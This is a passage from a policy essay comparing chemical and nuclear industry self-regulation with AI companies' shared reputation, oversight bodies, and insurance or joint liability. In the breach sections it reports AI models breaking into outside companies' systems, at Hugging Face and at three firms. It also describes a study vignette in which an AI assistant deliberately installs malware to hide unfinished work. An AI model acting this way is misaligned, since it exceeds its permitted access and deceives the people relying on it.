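The program still relies on this kind of audit. BSI, a company that certifies members, says in *Chemical Responsible Care* that companies must follow the program's guiding principles and its codes on product safety, process safety and security, and publicly report their performance. They must renew their certification every three years, and can certify either the program's own management system or a version that also covers ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. ANAB, an accreditation body, approves the auditors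 for the program's own system under an agreement with the ACC (*RCMS® Approval Program and Audit Service Providers*). In February 2026, the American Chemistry Council (2026) announced that Canada's chemical association would adopt the American certification model as the only route for its members.

### The nuclear industry's stronger enforcement

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute had several advantages over Responsible Care. It supervised fewer companies, and government regulation reduced competition among them. It could also count on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox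 wrote, the institute had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The ACC could at most expel a company, which would then no longer have to follow the code.

Nuclear operators also share a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, so an accident at one operator's plant can cost the others money directly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers can make their customers safer by inspecting them, charging riskier ones more, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall when the danger is a catastrophic accident that market pressure does too little to prevent.

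The comparison cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because the nuclear industry had all of them. The institute's own effect is also harder to measure because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, almost all firms in a concentrated industry typically join such a program at about the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

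## Whether AI companies share a reputation in the same way

Some writers on AI policy argue that a disaster at one AI company would hurt all the others, as Bhopal hurt chemical firms. AI companies would have a reputation commons if outsiders judged each partly by what the others did. Experiments suggest that people generalize from one AI system to all of them, but nobody seems to have shown that one developer's failure costs its rivals money.

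### Judging every AI by one

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two preregistered experiments. In Study 1, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its unfinished work, and its colleagues suffered as a result. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act morally or immorally and how much moral concern it deserved. They also answered the same questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

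The wrongdoing lowered opinion of the whole group, and the effect was not significantly different for chatbots and humans. In Study 2, which had 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal and the groups were much broader, covering AIs in general and humans in general. An AI's wrongdoing still lowered opinion of AIs, but a human's did not lower opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are an outgroup. Participants had also met many humans, so a story about one person could hardly change their view of humanity.

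These experiments measured attitudes toward AI systems, not the value of companies. Someone who thinks worse of all chatbots may keep paying for one, and may blame a particular developer if the story names it. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them.

Tirole's theory suggests that whether AI companies share a reputation depends on how much outsiders can see of each one. Trout argues that customers can already compare AI products on everyday reliability, because published tests measure how often chatbots make things up and reviewers report on the quality of the code chatbots write. Safety is harder to compare. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.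 AI companies may therefore have separate reputations for everyday reliability but a shared one for safety.

### The missing share-price evidence

No published event study appears to have measured how one AI company's failure affects its rivals' share prices. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors, but leaves the link to stock returns to future research.

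The closest evidence concerns successful model releases rather than accidents. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over five days, the shares most sensitive to AI news outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other common influences on returns. News from one developer can evidently move other companies' shares, but an accident may affect them differently, and most of those companies are not the developer's direct rivals.

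Until recently, two of the most important AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no public share price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). Google's parent company and Meta have been public for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI accident would affect their shares less. Barnett and King needed 254 trading days to estimate how each share normally moved, and Anthropic will not have that many until late 2027.

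Even then, the usual method could understate the damage. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns that AI news can move the market index researchers use as a benchmark. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Suppose an accident lowers all AI-dependent shares by 2% and leaves the rest unchanged, so the whole market falls by 0.8%. If an AI company's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, the method predicts a fall of 0.96%. The company's abnormal return is −1.04%, about half of the 2% its shareholders lost.

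### Blame after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that in July 2026, models it was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Officials directed their questions mainly at OpenAI. A Senate subcommittee opened an investigation into how the company had handled the breach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Rep. Casar's office published an oversight letter to OpenAI. But Senator Josh Hawley, who wrote to Altman about the Senate investigation, also cited warnings by Anthropic researchers. He asked about "other incidents of AI models going rogue" as well, CyberScoop reported. The *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen went further and treated the breach as a sign that the future experts had warned about had arrived.

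Freedman and Hadfield extended their criticism to "AI labs" and named Anthropic and Meta, but both companies had incidents of their own. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic was therefore criticized partly because OpenAI's failure had prompted it to look for its own. A developer that lost customers or public trust after the breach without having had such an incident would be better evidence of a reputation commons.

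### Penalties for one company or for all

The American government has so far restricted AI companies one at a time. The administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June 2026, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). It later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Behind the Curtain* (Axios).

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that Freedman and Hadfield support, could apply more widely. It would license outside organizations to evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

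If one company's failure helps such a bill pass, every leading developer will have to follow its rules. But it would be hard to attribute the law to a single incident. Axios describes pressure for government action building over several months, after disclosures by both Anthropic and OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act might also weaken the shared reputation, since outside evaluations would help the public tell careful companies from careless ones. The public would then blame companies less for one another's failures.

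### The argument for acting together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They reasoned that many AI companies would prefer to develop their systems more safely, but that a company that spends time on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. They wrote that cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, share the gains from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, and gain little if others cooperate and they don't. It is also more likely when every developer stands to suffer if none of them cooperates, a condition they called "Shared Downside". They analyzed a pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledged that AI might not work that way.

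When companies share a reputation, a disaster at one hurts them all, so even a careful company is exposed to the carelessness of others. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it is careless and no chance if it is careful, and a disaster at any of them would cost every developer $100 billion. One developer's carelessness then costs each of the five an expected $2 billion. If being careful costs a developer $5 billion in money and lost sales, each saves an expected $3 billion by being careless, whatever the others do. But when all five are careless, each loses an expected $10 billion, twice what it would lose if all were careful. A developer that is careful alone does worst, with an expected loss of $13 billion, because it bears the $5 billion cost of caution and an expected $8 billion from the other four's carelessness.

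Employees of these companies describe a similar problem. In 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, applies the idea of a shared reputation to rare catastrophes, using nuclear power as the main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle to protect the industry from further publicity. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to harm every developer and perhaps cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in investment and public trust. No such accident had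 happened when Trout wrote in December 2025, so the prediction was based on comparisons with other industries.

Trout adds that the problem would remain even if every developer wanted to benefit the public. If many developers independently decide whether a powerful system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first. The more developers there are, the more likely such a mistake becomes. This is called the "unilateralist's curse", and it gives companies a reason to share information as well as to police one another.

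### What the industry has set up

AI companies' existing arrangements are much looser than Responsible Care, under which chemical companies at least assessed themselves against a common code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and practices. Trout thinks it could be the start of an industry body but falls far short of the nuclear industry's institute. Leading developers also write their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them.

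In 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave more than 50 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, a chance to test its Mythos model before public release. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* makes the case for turning it into a permanent body for the whole industry. The author, who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, argues that industries have built such bodies when they realized that one member's failure could threaten them all. The essay names four things that make self-governance more credible:

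- independent assessment by experts
- a cost to companies that stay out
- participation broad enough to prevent free riding
- regulators, insurers or courts that give the body's judgments force

Glasswing had outside experts but could not block a release, and OpenAI responded by announcing a security initiative of its own. The author proposes that cloud providers and large customers require any model they use to be certified, so companies that stayed out would lose their business. The author also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel, in which competitors would need permission from Anthropic and other established companies to operate.

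By July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers had all backed outside testing, though they disagreed about who should run it.

| Proponent | Model for the body | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The US aviation regulator | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The body that supervises American brokers | Companies would fund it under federal oversight; reviews would start as voluntary and could become mandatory |
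| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The international nuclear agency | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |

Axios notes that large companies have the lawyers and technical staff for a complex certification process, while startups and developers of open models would struggle. Critics therefore fear that the rules would protect the companies that helped write them. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that certification might also be ineffective, since it had no detectable effect when auditors checked management systems rather than results. Testing the AI models themselves would examine the source of the danger more directly.

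### Where AI differs from chemicals

The free riders in the chemical industry tended to be small firms whose absence hardly troubled outsiders. In AI, a developer outside the agreement may have models nearly as capable as the members' models. Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run, and they are closing the gap with American companies. Altman's proposal would deny developers that refuse certification access to American models and markets, and cloud providers could refuse to host their models. But neither measure would stop people from running a downloaded model on their own computers.

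A company's failure may also benefit its rivals. According to the letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff, one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended Anthropic's models. The lab was on an American trade blacklist, so investors may have expected customers to turn to a supplier beyond Washington's control. This single case followed a government order rather than an accident, so it cannot show how customers usually respond, but it is a reason not to assume that AI companies share a reputation. If companies expect to gain customers from their rivals' accidents, they have a stronger reason to avoid their own but little reason to pay for a program that prevents accidents at other companies.

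Disclosure by AI companies has not calmed the public so far. Barnett and King thought plant tours and outreach had made chemical accidents less alarming, but Axios traces the recent pressure for AI regulation to the companies' own disclosures. A company that admits a failure may raise alarm about the whole industry, which gives its rivals a reason to prefer silence.

Even if disclosure did come to reassure the public, people could still misjudge the danger. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the intrusion itself secret. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed when they happened, and Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to report them. A year with few disclosures could mean that AI companies had become safer, or that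 they had missed or concealed their failures.

### Enforcement, insurance and joint liability

Antitrust law limits what AI companies can do about a careless rival, as it did for chemical firms. A joint agreement to delay new models or cut off a competitor could look like an attempt to restrict competition, even if safety were the real motive.

Free Systems proposes a way to enforce a code without asking competitors to punish one another. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it, because breaking the promise may deceive the public. Online advertisers already have a code that works this way, and their association has taken more than 120 compliance actions. This approach needs no new law, but it gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can only be held to what they have promised.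 A regulator with the power to set requirements, which Amodei wants, could also bind companies that never committed to the code.

Another proposal, which Trout attributes to Benjamin Gil Friedman, would make AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not pay for. Similarly, American nuclear operators must already help cover one another's losses after a major accident. Trout thinks joint liability would make the companies' common interest clearer but might not be enough to make them act on it.

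The example of the five developers shows why. Suppose a disaster also causes $500 billion of damage to the public, and the law makes the five developers pay equal shares. A careless developer now faces a 2% chance of losing $200 billion, an expected cost of $4 billion, which is still less than the $5 billion cost of caution. Its carelessness costs the other four an expected total of $16 billion, up from $8 billion, so they have more reason to police it, though they still need a lawful way to do so.

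Trout's preferred solution is to require the major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. Government backing could protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law, and the insurer could charge riskier companies more. In the example, a fair premium for the public damage would be $10 billion for a careless developer and nothing for a careful one, so caution would be cheaper. But the insurer would have to know which developers were careless. Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers lack a trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risks, and expect independent verification to provide one.
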